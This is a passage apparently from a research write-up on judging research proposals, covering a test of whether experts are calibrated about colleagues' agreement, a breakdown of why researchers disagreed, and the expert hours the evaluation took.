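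A project could at least test whether experts are calibrated about each other by asking them how likely another expert is to make the same choice, then comparing their answers with colleagues' choices. If colleagues agree with 77% of the choices that experts gave a 90% chance of agreement, the experts are overconfident about agreement, whichever proposals are better. The colleagues would have to judge without seeing the AI verdict that the first experts saw.

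Further work might settle some of the researchers' disagreements. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading could fix. In 23%, they made different predictions, such as how well a technique would work, and doing the research could eventually test these. In 21%, they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently, which no experiment could settle.

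This kind of check takes a lot of expert time. For every 15 proposals, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and another 60 minutes in discussion. With four researchers per proposal, that comes to about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final test.
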